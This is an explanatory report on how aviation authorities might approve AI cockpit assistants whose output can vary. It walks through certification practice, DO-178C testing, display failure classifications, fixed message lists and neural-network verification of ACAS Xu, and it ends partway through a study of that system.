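# Approving AI-enabled interfaces whose outputs can change in service

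## What is being approved, and how can its output change?

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules that apply to it. In aviation, it covers cockpit displays as well as wings and engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this finding in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes it in the European Union. Medicine and other safety-critical fields have comparable procedures under other names, and "approval" here refers to all of them. Engineers write the rules that determine what a conventional display shows, and they can explain those rules to the authority. An AI component is harder to approve because its behaviour comes from training on data, and its output may differ next month or on the next attempt.

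### How certification works

The applicant is usually a company that designs aircraft, engines or equipment, though US law lets any interested person apply for a type certificate (reprinted in ARSA, 2024). According to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a type certificate is the authority's statement that the applicant has shown the design to comply with all applicable requirements. A separate airworthiness certificate gives permission to operate an aircraft. A company that wants to add a new display to an existing aircraft type can apply for a supplemental type certificate.

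Section 21.20 of the US regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement, to show the FAA how it did so, and to certify in a statement that it has complied. The applicant and the FAA start from a certification basis, the set of rules that the design must meet. The applicant then drafts certification plans. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, these name the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will demonstrate compliance with each regulation. FAA staff check that the proposed methods are technically sound.

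Such a method is a means of compliance. Applicants can often use an existing one. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, notes in its glossary of AI certification that regulators accept ARP4754 and ARP4761, two documents from the standards body SAE on developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety. Applicants may also propose another method. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on the rule for equipment in large aeroplanes, offers "acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting that rule. But the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which came out of meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024, records that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI.

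None of these methods can work until the applicant has stated the equipment's intended function, which is what the equipment is for. The authority evaluates the equipment against this statement. FAA rules require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. A vague statement, such as "supports the crew", gives an evaluator little to test. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking anyone who proposes an AI system which high-level task it supports, which decisions or actions it may influence, where the boundaries of its operational domain lie, and what it should not be used for.

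The authority expects more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Engineers work out what would happen if each function on board were lost or malfunctioned. The consequences determine the function's development assurance level, which is how rigorously it must be developed. The five levels, A to E, correspond to five classes of hazard: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. DO-178C, the core standard for airborne software, has stricter requirements for the levels with more severe hazards. The appropriate level also depends on the type of operation. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone, even for a system that could lead to loss of control. For AI, the agency wants to begin with functions whose failure would have minor effects and move to more critical ones as experience accumulates.

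### Products under development, and an example

Companies are already working on AI that would advise pilots. On 28 May 2026 Airbus announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Airbus (2026) mentions exploring AI models on board aircraft, but its example is automatic object recognition rather than advice. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reports that an Airbus AI specialist sees pilot assistance as one of the first applications.

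FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, is closer to the cases that are hard to approve. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes it as a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a competition at EASA's AI Days in Cologne in September 2026, where the programme also included large language models (EASA, 2026). Conference attendees chose the winner by vote, so being a finalist does not bring the system closer to certification. The name stands for facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. The company's brochure for investors and partners, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, says the system will guide a crew through those steps in emergencies such as smoke in the cockpit. The brochure does not specify whether the software writes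 its own sentences or fills in fixed fields, which matters a great deal for certification.

A third system has already flown. In July 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) reported in *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) that partners in the DARWIN project had tested an assistant in simulated emergencies with people on board. The FAA would object to the name, because its roadmap says AI "cannot be a copilot" and that human-sounding labels blur who is responsible. The designer is responsible for the system, and the pilot needs to understand it as equipment that has its own modes and malfunctions in different ways from a colleague.

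Suppose a company wants to certify a cockpit assistant that advises the crew after a system failure. The assistant receives the aircraft's fault signals, altitude, fuel, weather and the distance to nearby airports. The company has built two versions, each containing a trained model. In version A, the model selects which of 40 fixed messages written by engineers to display. In version B, a language model writes the advice as free text.

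If a hydraulic system fails during an approach, Version A might display "Hydraulic system lost. Run checklist. Expect longer landing distance." Version B might give the same warning in different words, add that a longer runway lies 40 miles to the east, and recommend diverting there. Both versions have the same intended function and much of the same hazard analysis. The assurance level would probably depend more on malfunction than on loss, because the crew still has its checklists if the screen goes blank but may land on a runway that is too short if the assistant gives wrong advice that looks right.

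### Four ways the output can vary

The most familiar source of variation is a new input. An altimeter shows a different number when the aircraft climbs, and version A shows a different message when the fault is electrical. The authority approved the way the software responds to inputs, and the software has not changed since. Problems arise when inputs drift outside the conditions the developer considered, for instance because an airline begins flying to a kind of airport that the training data did not cover. The FAA expects the developer to consider the range of conditions throughout the product's life, and it handles later departures from that range through the same in-service safety programme that covers conventional systems.

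Variation can also arise when the input stays exactly the same. A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score z for every candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

It then draws one token at random with those probabilities. The developer chooses T, the "temperature". Suppose that only two candidates matter, "divert" and "continue", and that "divert" scores one point higher. At T = 1 the software produces "divert" 73% of the time, and at T = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. As T approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. The chance of some variation also grows with the length of the message. If the leading token has a 95% chance at each of 60 steps, fewer than 5% of runs produce the message made up entirely of leading tokens. Much of this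 variation is harmless rewording, but a change of one token can also replace "divert" with "continue".

Developers can turn off the random draw by always taking the highest-scoring token. The output may still vary a little, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that split a calculation into parallel parts do not always add the parts in the same order. The difference rarely matters unless two candidates are almost tied, when it can change which one is chosen. In version B, this can also change the rest of the output, because every later token depends on the ones before it. The effect is smaller in version A, where a near-tie between two of the 40 messages could go either way.

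In adaptation, the model stays the same but the system around it supplies new material: the crew's earlier questions, a record of one captain's preferences, or pages that the software retrieves from the airline's manuals. If the airline revises a manual, version B may then give different advice for the same hydraulic failure, even though nobody has changed the model. Formally, this is a case of new inputs, but engineers cannot specify in advance the contents of documents that other people have yet to write, as they can the range of altitudes or fuel quantities that a sensor will report.

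Finally, the model itself may change. The developer may retrain it on data from service or replace it with a newer one. If version B relied on a model that an outside supplier runs on its own servers, the supplier could replace it. EASA says AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, as well as to changes in operating context and data quality. An update that improves the advice on average can still make it worse for a particular failure.

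### What freezing the model achieves

A frozen model's parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change in service. The FAA's main distinction is between learned AI, which is frozen in this way, and learning AI, which keeps changing while in use. The developer of a learned AI system trains it, assures the safety of that specific version and then releases it. The developer may collect data in service and train a successor, but each new version goes through safety assurance again, which limits how often updates can come. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning AI system, so the assurance has to address the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and thinks it may require new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification. The Air Current reports that early certification efforts in aviation concentrate on frozen models.

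Freezing the parameters deals with less of the variation than one might expect.

| Source of variation | Does freezing remove it? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | No, and a useful display has to respond to them | A declared range of operating conditions |
| Random sampling and rounding | No | Always taking the top-scoring token; fixing the order of calculation |
| Memory and retrieved documents | No | Clearing the memory between flights; holding the documents under the same control as the software |
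| Retraining or replacement | Yes, until someone installs a new version | Assurance of each new version |

Systems with memory and retrieval are hard to place in the FAA's two classes. The roadmap separates the classes by whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in the operational environment. A frozen language model with a growing memory seems to meet both descriptions, since its parameters are static but its behaviour changes with use. An applicant could present version B as learned AI because its parameters are static, but an evaluator would still have good reason to ask who controls everything else the model reads.

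### Deterministic, predictable and possible to list

Discussions of AI certification often focus on whether a system is deterministic, which means only that it always gives the same output for the same input. The Air Current points out that a frozen machine-learning model on suitable hardware may be deterministic, although people sometimes use the word to distinguish conventional software from machine learning. Version B could therefore be deterministic if its random draw were switched off and its arithmetic controlled. This would help the company because an engineer who found bad advice in a test could reproduce it and investigate.

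A system is predictable if someone who understands it can say what it will do with a given input before running it. Conventional engineering supports such predictions because designers can trace each piece of the software to a requirement. The FAA writes that this is not possible in a learned system, where a neural network may consist of thousands of weights performing simple arithmetic that nobody can trace to the higher-level requirements. The agency adds that engineers may be unable to identify the anomalous behaviour in advance. A frozen, deterministic version B can therefore still surprise its developers on the first input they did not test. Conversely, a system that varies its phrasing at random but always recommends the longer runway when the hydraulics fail is predictable in the respect that matters to the crew.

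Whether people can list all the outputs that might appear on the screen is a separate question. Version A has 40 possible outputs, and an evaluator can read them all in an afternoon. This would remain true if version A chose among them at random, which would make it neither deterministic nor predictable. An evaluator cannot read all of version B's possible outputs, however repeatable the software is, because they include every text the model could compose for any combination of fault, weather, fuel and position.

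An evaluator who has read all 40 messages knows that version A will never show any other sentence. But the trained model selects which message appears, so reading the messages gives no evidence about whether the hydraulic message will appear when the hydraulics fail and stay off the screen when they have not.

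## How are displays with varying content approved today?

A certified altimeter display can show thousands of different altitudes, and no evaluator has read through them one by one. The instrument measures air pressure. Below about 36,000 feet, and with the standard pressure setting, software can convert the pressure p (in hectopascals) into an altitude h (in feet) with this formula:

h = 145,366 × (1 − (p / 1013.25)^0.1903)

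An air pressure of 696.8 hectopascals converts to an altitude of about 10,000 feet. The authority approves the rule for this conversion, the rules for drawing the result on the screen, and the evidence that the software follows these rules. An evaluator who accepts all three has no reason to approve a reading of 10,020 feet separately from a reading of 10,000 feet.

The evidence has to show that the software meets its requirements and that those requirements describe a display pilots can use safely. DO-178C covers the software, and other guidance covers failures, layout and behaviour.

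### From requirements to tested code

RTCA, a US standards organisation, published DO-178C in 2011. The standard lets the developer choose the programming language and design, but sets objectives for the development process and the evidence it must produce.

The developer begins with high-level requirements, which describe what the software does as seen from outside. For example, an altimeter's software might be required to display altitude to the nearest 20 feet and to replace the number with a red X if the pressure data are more than one second old. Most of these requirements trace back to a need of the aircraft system. Designers sometimes add a requirement that does not, perhaps the one-second limit, and must report it to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment in case it creates a new hazard.

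Low-level requirements add the formula, the number format, the rounding and the order of the checks, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Reviewers then trace the links between requirements and code in both directions, looking for requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Learned software lacks such links and needs other evidence.

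Testers write their tests from the requirements, because a test derived from the code could confirm a programmer's mistake. They group inputs that the software should treat alike and try values inside each group and at its edges. For the one-second limit, they might supply data that are 0.9 and 1.1 seconds old. They also try abnormal inputs, such as an impossible pressure. A limited number of tests can support a claim about every altitude because the same requirement applies to the whole group and the same few lines of code handle it. If the software could treat 12,340 feet differently from 12,360 for reasons that nobody could find in the code, the tests would be weak evidence about the altitudes between those tested.

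While the tests run, a tool records structural coverage, which is the parts of the code they exercise. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that has no purpose. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

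Suppose that the software removes the altitude if two sources disagree and no third source is available, or if a sensor reports a fault. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Sources disagree | No third source | Sensor fault | Altitude removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the sources disagree, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the third source, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the sensor fault. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, but a program that didn't check the third source or the sensor fault would pass both.

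Level A also requires someone other than the author to carry out the verification for 30 of its 71 objectives, compared with 18 of 69 at level B and 5 of 62 at level C. At level A, the developer must also verify any machine instructions the compiler produces that do not correspond directly to the source code.

A team can meet all 71 objectives and still deliver a dangerous display if the high-level requirements were wrong and the software implements them exactly.

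### Why a wrong altitude is worse than none

The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (AC 25-11B, 2014) covers the display itself in large aeroplanes. The applicant lists the ways each displayed item could fail and works out the effect on the flight. The FAA distinguishes errors that the system or the crew can easily detect from misleading information, which is erroneous data that the crew would take for correct.

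The agency gives example classifications drawn from displays that it has already certified. It states the probability targets in words, such as "remote", to which its *System Design and Analysis* attaches numbers. For barometric altitude, the two together give:

| Failure | Classification | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all displays, including the standby | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
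| Loss of all primary displays | Major to hazardous | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Misleading altitude on both primary displays | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Misleading altitude on the standby only | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
| Misleading altitude on one primary display, with the standby lost or wrong | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

The applicant has to make it between 100 and 10,000 times rarer for both primary displays to show the same wrong altitude than for both to go blank. Pilots can see that blank displays are a problem and turn to the standby instrument, but they have no obvious reason to look at the standby when both displays show the same altitude. If they do look, they find that it disagrees with both displays, and in cloud they may descend into the ground before they work out which reading is right.

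The difference is smaller for some other items. Vertical speed is rated "major" whether the reading is lost or misleading. Loss of the required readings on more than one engine is hazardous, while misleading readings are catastrophic, because a thrust reading that is too high during take-off can lead directly to a runway overrun.

The applicant then has to show that the design meets the target. Suppose each primary display shows a misleading altitude once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both occur in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the allowed probability. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both displays, such failures alone contribute 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the allowed probability. This is why the FAA advises against using the same processor to produce a value and to flag it as wrong, and warns that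 identical processors may fail in the same way.

A programming error is one such common cause, since both displays may run the same software. Engineers have no accepted way to assign a probability to such an error, and DO-178C does not assign failure rates to its levels. The applicant instead relies on rigorous development, which would normally mean level A for software that shows altitude on both primary displays.

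None of the examples exactly matches the cockpit assistant described earlier. The closest is a display of misleading crew procedures, which the FAA classifies as anywhere from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure and the situation. An assistant that covers many kinds of failure would presumably be classified by the worst advice it could give, and the FAA would have to agree with the applicant's assessment.

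### Layouts that change

Modern displays also change what they show and where. A traffic warning may open over a map, and an attitude indicator may drop less important symbols when the aircraft is in an unusual position, to help the pilot recover. The FAA accepts both, within limits. Windows should have fixed sizes and positions. Pop-ups should appear when a value reaches a predetermined condition, without hiding information the crew needs at the time. If two appear at once in the same area, the software should rank them by how critical they are. Once a pilot dismisses one, another should not appear without a new reason.

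The software that controls the windows must be developed at least as rigorously as the most critical function in any of them. If one window shows level A information, the window manager should be level A too, even if every other window shows only trivial information.

Display layouts get stricter treatment than the values shown on them. The FAA wants applicants to design and evaluate "all possible display configurations" available to the crew in normal conditions, checking arrangement, visibility and interference. No one asks them to evaluate every altitude a display could show. Applicants can evaluate every layout because designers chose the layouts in advance. An interface that composed its own layouts would have no predetermined set to evaluate.

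### What the crew must be able to predict

Correct information in a sensible place can still confuse people if they do not understand what the equipment is doing. In 2013 the FAA added section 25.1302 to its rules for large aeroplanes to reduce crew errors that stem from design. EASA had adopted the same requirements in 2006. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) contains the rule, and an advisory circular of the same title, AC 25.1302-1 (2013), explains how to comply with it.

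Under the rule, controls and information must be clear, accessible and suited to the crew's tasks, and the equipment must help the crew manage errors that are reasonably likely in service. The requirement most relevant to varying output is that "operationally-relevant behavior" must be "predictable and unambiguous". The FAA explains that a trained crew should know what the system is doing and why, and should be able to remember enough to predict what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. The requirement was a response to automated systems, some of which contributed to accidents by changing modes in ways that crews neither expected nor understood.

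This is a test of what the crew can predict, so pilots do not have to know the code or the internal logic. An opaque model inside an assistant would therefore not break the rule by itself, but the applicant would have to show that a trained crew can anticipate the assistant's operationally relevant behaviour. Rewording the advice may cause difficulty even if its meaning stays the same, because the FAA also wants cockpit messages to use text consistently, and a crew that has learned to recognise one phrase may take longer to understand another.

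During the consultation, the aircraft maker Cessna objected that the criteria were highly subjective and would lead to different findings at different agencies and offices. The FAA replied that the lack of any criteria caused such differences, and that experience would refine the methods. Cessna had a point about the subjectivity, since the FAA acknowledges in its own display guidance that much of the compliance work depends on subjective evaluations. It recommends collecting opinions from several people, including pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists.

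An applicant can choose from several kinds of evidence. A statement of similarity compares the display with one the authority has already approved. Drawings may be enough for a simple layout change, and calculations can show whether a pilot can see an instrument from the seat. In an evaluation, the applicant has people assess the display in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft and reports the results. A test is similar but more formal. It uses equipment that matches the final design, and an FAA representative is present. The more novel, complex and integrated the feature, the more rigorous the evidence should be. For a new way of managing displayed information, the FAA recommends simulation or flight tests of typical operational scenarios and does not accept analysis alone.

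Pilots in these sessions see only a sample of the possible screens. They might fly an approach, lose an engine and divert, seeing whatever altitudes and warnings come up on the way. Flight tests restrict the sample further, because the team has to find or create the conditions and can try only what is safe. The sample is informative for a conventional display, where the format stays the same as the values change. A pilot who can read 12,340 feet at a glance can also read 12,360. There is no similar reason to think that a pilot who understood one generated paragraph will understand the next.

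### Established ways to let content vary

ARINC 661 is an industry standard for the connection between a cockpit display and the systems that supply its content. The display computer holds a library of components, such as labels, buttons and map symbols. A definition file, prepared before flight, specifies which components appear on each page and where. In flight, a system such as the fuel system updates those components by sending a number, a colour from a fixed set of styles, or an instruction to hide a label. When a pilot presses a button, the display sends a message back to that system. The display's developer can verify the library once, and the supplier of the fuel system can then revise its page without rewriting the display software.

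The standard controls the components much more tightly than the meaning of their contents. A label has a position and a maximum length, but the application can send any string of characters within that length. Version B of the assistant could put its advice into an ordinary ARINC 661 label, but the evidence that the advice is right would have to come from outside the standard.

The contents of navigation databases change after the aircraft enters service. The databases hold runways, routes and radio beacons, and airlines load a new edition every 28 days. The authority accepts the process that produces the editions rather than examining each one. The supplier shows that this process complies with DO-200B, an RTCA standard for processing aeronautical data. The supplier must meet requirements for accuracy, resolution, completeness and timeliness, with stricter assurance where an error could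 do more harm. It must also be able to trace each item to its origin, and it uses checksums to detect accidental changes on the way to the aircraft.

A checksum cannot detect that a runway length was already wrong when the airport published it, so the process also needs plausibility checks on the data. DO-200B covers the data but not the display software, which the developer has already verified and which always presents the runway-length field as a runway length. If a language model retrieves a page from the airline's manual and paraphrases it, a controlled process may guarantee that the page is current and intact, but not that the paraphrase is faithful.

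DO-178C also allows for user-modifiable software, which an airline may change within limits set at the original certification, without a new review by the authority, the aircraft maker or the equipment supplier. An airline might, for example, change the reports that a monitoring system prepares for its maintenance staff. The applicant has to show that no such change can interfere with the protected part of the system, whether the protection is provided by hardware, software or the tool that the airline uses to make changes. Software that provides the protection needs the same software level as the functions it protects.

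A frequently updated assistant that advises pilots on where to land does not fit this category, even if it is walled off from the flight instruments. The category is for changes that cannot harm safety, whatever the airline does within its limits. A barrier can stop a faulty assistant from corrupting the altimeter, but the crew can still read the faulty advice and act on it.

### What a proof covered in a syringe driver

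A mathematical proof can cover all inputs that satisfy its assumptions, whereas tests try only selected inputs. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) gives a medical example of what such a proof can establish about a user interface. It studies the T34, a battery-powered pump that delivers drugs from a syringe over 24 hours, often in palliative care. The manufacturer's code is proprietary, so Jean reconstructed the pump's behaviour and wrote a prototype. The results apply to that prototype, not to the pump that nurses use.

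Jean first drew up a list of hazards and safety requirements from a generic model of infusion pumps, then described the interface as a set of states. In one state, the screen displays a prompt to start the infusion. If the user presses "Yes", the pump moves to another state and the screen shows that the infusion is running. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, an alert appears. Jean checked this model against the requirements by hand before writing the program in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that comes with a tool that attempts to prove statements about the code.

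SPARK has five levels of assurance: stone, bronze, silver, gold and platinum. The prototype's syringe data, screen display and control system reached silver, which means the tool proved that they have no run-time errors, such as a number too large for its variable. Proving that the program meets its specification is the aim at the next level, gold. For example, Jean wrote a condition that the function calculating the flow rate must not return more than 5 millilitres per hour. The printed log records proofs that the calculation will not overflow or divide by zero, but no proof of that limit.

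The proof excluded the library that draws the interface, and Jean set aside the violations that the tool reported related to it. For the screen display to reach gold, the program would also have to limit the length of its text so that a message could not run off the small screen.

Jean found the clearest problem with the interface by comparing the screens with the safety requirements. After a nurse inserts a syringe, the real T34 shows "Check Syringe" on one line and "Loaded Correctly" on the next. An inexperienced user may take the first line as an instruction and start checking a syringe that the pump has already accepted, which could delay treatment. The proof tool could not have found this problem, because displaying those two lines is not a run-time error. A proof at a higher level could rule out the combination, but only after someone had noticed that it was confusing and written a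 requirement against it.

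## How does approval by listing the permitted outputs work?

Version A of the cockpit assistant shows only messages that engineers wrote in advance, so the company can give the authority every message to read. A permitted-output list contains everything an interface may show and the rules for showing each item. The AI component chooses from the list, and conventional software draws the screen.

No aviation authority appears to prescribe this method for AI or to have a name for it. It is an inference from established practice, since the FAA already expects applicants to evaluate every display layout, rank competing pop-ups and classify the effects of failures. Official guidance on this may take time. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, but Ryan reports that the agency had not responded to the public comments as of September 2026. In the United States, the FAA's human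 factors advisers called the guidance on cockpit alerts "woefully out of date" and asked for research to support new design standards (Holder, 2024, *FAA REDAC Subcommittee on Human Factors Findings and Recommendations*). A company that wanted to use a list for version A would have to propose it and persuade the authority to accept it.

### Writing the list

Each entry needs an exact text and format, the conditions under which the message may appear, and a priority. The entry for the hydraulic message might look like this:

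| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 12 |
| Text | Hydraulic system lost. Run checklist. Expect longer landing distance. |
| Format | Amber, three lines, one sentence per line |
| May appear when | Pressure in a hydraulic system has been below its limit for 5 seconds |
| Disappears when | Pressure has been normal for 30 seconds, or the crew dismisses the message |
| Priority | 7 of 40 |

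Conventional software can check the pressure independently and block message 12 if the model chooses it while the pressure is normal. But this check cannot make the model choose message 12 when the pressure falls. The company could add a rule that always shows the message when the pressure is low, but then the model would have no part in deciding when to show it.

A trained model is most useful for messages whose conditions engineers cannot fully write down, so the conditions give the least protection for those messages. For example, whether to show "Consider diverting" may depend on the fault, the weather, the fuel and the distance to several airports. Engineers can still write a partial condition, such as requiring that the aircraft is airborne and at least one fault is active. That keeps the message off the screen on the ground but leaves most of the decision to the model.

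### Assessing the harm

The applicant then works out what could happen if each message appeared wrongly, late or not at all. Suppose the list also contains "Runway long enough. Continue approach."

| Message | Shown wrongly | Shown late | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic system lost | The crew runs a checklist for a failure that has not happened | The crew has less time to plan the landing | The crew relies on the aircraft's ordinary hydraulic warning |
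| Runway long enough | The aircraft may run off the end of the runway | The crew may already have abandoned the approach | The crew works out the landing distance itself |

Like a wrong altitude, a wrong runway message is much more dangerous than a missing one.

The assessment also limits how often the model may choose wrongly. Suppose the authority accepts a measured error rate for a trained model. If relevant failures occur once in 1,000 flight hours and the model picks the wrong message in one failure out of 100, the crew would see wrong advice 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, which is the limit for a major failure condition. If wrong advice could be hazardous, the limit would be 10⁻⁷, and the model could choose wrongly in at most one failure out of 10,000.

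The company may find it easier to delete the runway message than to reach that accuracy. The assistant could then never show that message, and the effects of the next most harmful message would determine how rigorous development must be.

### Trying the messages on pilots

Pilots similar to those who will fly the aircraft read each message in a mock-up or simulator and explain what they would do. With only 40 messages, 12 pilots can each read the whole list.

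A group of 12 pilots will find common misunderstandings but may miss rarer ones. If one pilot in ten would misread a message, the chance that at least one of the 12 will is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If one pilot in 50 would misread it, the chance is 22%. Simulator sessions can also show whether a crew notices a message during a busy approach and has time to act on it.

Messages that are clear by themselves can mislead in combination, like the two lines on the syringe driver that a nurse could read together as an instruction. Forty messages make 780 pairs, which an engineer can review in 13 hours at a minute each. If "Land at nearest airport" and "Continue to destination" are both on the list, the engineer can add a rule that they never appear together.

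### Passing a number instead of a text

In operation, the model sends the display software nothing but the numbers of the messages it has chosen. The display software then takes four steps:

1. It rejects any number outside the range 1 to 40, any repeated number and any request that is more than one second old.
2. It checks the conditions for each remaining message.
3. It sorts the messages by priority and keeps the top three.
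4. It copies their texts from its own protected memory and draws them.

The company can develop this software under DO-178C, like the software for any other display. If the software works as specified, no fault in the model can put a 41st message on the screen. This would also be true of a language model, provided that the display software accepted only numbers from it.

The connection carries each message as six binary digits. These can represent 64 values, so 24 are invalid when the list has 40 messages. But an electrical disturbance that flips one digit could turn 12 (001100) into 13 (001101), which is also valid. Engineers can add a seventh digit, set so that the number of ones is always even, which lets the software detect any single flipped digit.

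The company also has to decide what the crew sees after a rejection. An empty screen could mean that the assistant has no advice or that it has failed. The list therefore needs a status message, such as "Advice unavailable", which the display software can show without using the model. The company has to assess that message as well, since a crew may lose time waiting for an assistant that has stopped working.

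### Counting and testing the screens

Although the list has only 40 messages, it allows many more screens. If between one and three messages could appear in any order, the number of screens would be:

40 + (40 × 39) + (40 × 39 × 38) = 60,880

With a fixed priority order, the same two messages always appear in the same order, so each pair counts once instead of twice. Each group of three counts once instead of six times:

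40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,700

The priority order therefore removes more than four-fifths of the screens. It also helps the crew, who always find the more urgent message above the less urgent one. Each pair the rules forbid removes another 39 screens: the pair by itself and the 38 groups of three that contain it. The total rises quickly as the list grows, and a list of 100 messages would allow 166,750 screens even with a fixed order.

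Numbers inside messages increase the total further. Suppose one message ends with a landing distance, such as "6,400 feet". The list can give a rule for that field that permits only multiples of 100 from 2,000 to 14,900, written with a comma after the thousands. This allows 130 values. The message appears on 781 of the 10,700 screens, so the total becomes 9,919 + (781 × 130) = 111,449.

Testers do not have to examine all of these screens. As with the altimeter, they group the cases that the software handles in the same way and test each group and its edges:

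| What varies | What the testers try |
|---|---|
| Message number | 0, 1, 40, 41 and a corrupted value |
| Number of messages requested | None, one, three and four |
| Order | Every pair, sent with the less urgent message first |
| Length | The three longest messages together |
| Landing distance | 1,900, 2,000, 6,400, 14,900 and 15,000 feet, and a missing value |

Testing every message alone and every pair takes 820 tests, and the other cases add a few dozen. The pair tests are also good evidence about groups of three if the software sorts messages by comparing two priorities at a time. Reviewers can confirm this by reading the code. None of these tests is evidence about the model's choices.

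A range rule catches impossible numbers but lets plausible mistakes through. AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet, describes an example from EASA's guidance in which speech recognition picks out an air traffic controller's instruction and suggests the new radio frequency to the crew. The aviation voice band runs from 118.000 to 136.975 megahertz and contains 760 channels at 25-kilohertz spacing. A rule based on that band would reject 142.500. If the controller said 123.100 and the software transcribed it as 132.100, the rule would accept the mistake because 132.100 is also a real channel. Engineers could narrow the rule to frequencies that the navigation database lists for nearby airspace, which would catch the error unless a nearby controller also used 132.100.

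It is safer for the model to choose the message and for conventional software to calculate the landing distance from the aircraft's performance tables. The model then cannot supply a wrong distance, although it can still choose the message at the wrong time.

### A permitted output can still be wrong

Approval of the list establishes that each message is acceptable in at least one situation. The crew needs the message that the model chooses to be acceptable in the situation they are actually in. If A(m, s) means that message m is acceptable in situation s, and c(s) is the message the model chooses in that situation, the two claims are:

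- **Approved list:** for every m, there is some s for which A(m, s) is true.
- **Correct choice:** for every s within the intended conditions of use, A(c(s), s) is true.

A model can show only permitted outputs and still choose the wrong one for the situation. For example, it could show "Consider diverting" after every fault. Rules about when each message may be displayed can block some of these errors, but only where engineers know how to write them.

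### Five advisories in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has an even shorter list. It can advise a weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right turn, or report "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is needed. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second. The designers worked out the best advisory for a very large number of situations in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

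Approving the five advisories is quick, but showing that the networks choose well among them is difficult. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove ten properties of those choices. Each network contains 300 units that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. If an analyst fixes which of the two each unit outputs, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard methods can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, so the researchers' program, also called Reluplex, fixes a unit only when it has to. It searches for an input that violates a given property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

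| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
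| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region (three properties) | 1 for each | Proved |

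The researchers later judged the 35 violations acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. But the violation after "weak left" was a real error, because the network disagreed with the original table. The team planned to retrain that network. The proofs also have a small weakness, as Reluplex used rounded arithmetic. The team monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected a result.

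Each of these properties concerns a single decision, but a collision usually follows a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore studied the networks and the movement of the aircraft together. To make the problem as easy as they could for the system, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so they could run the networks on every relevant point. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, from situations in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally and had no vertical separation.

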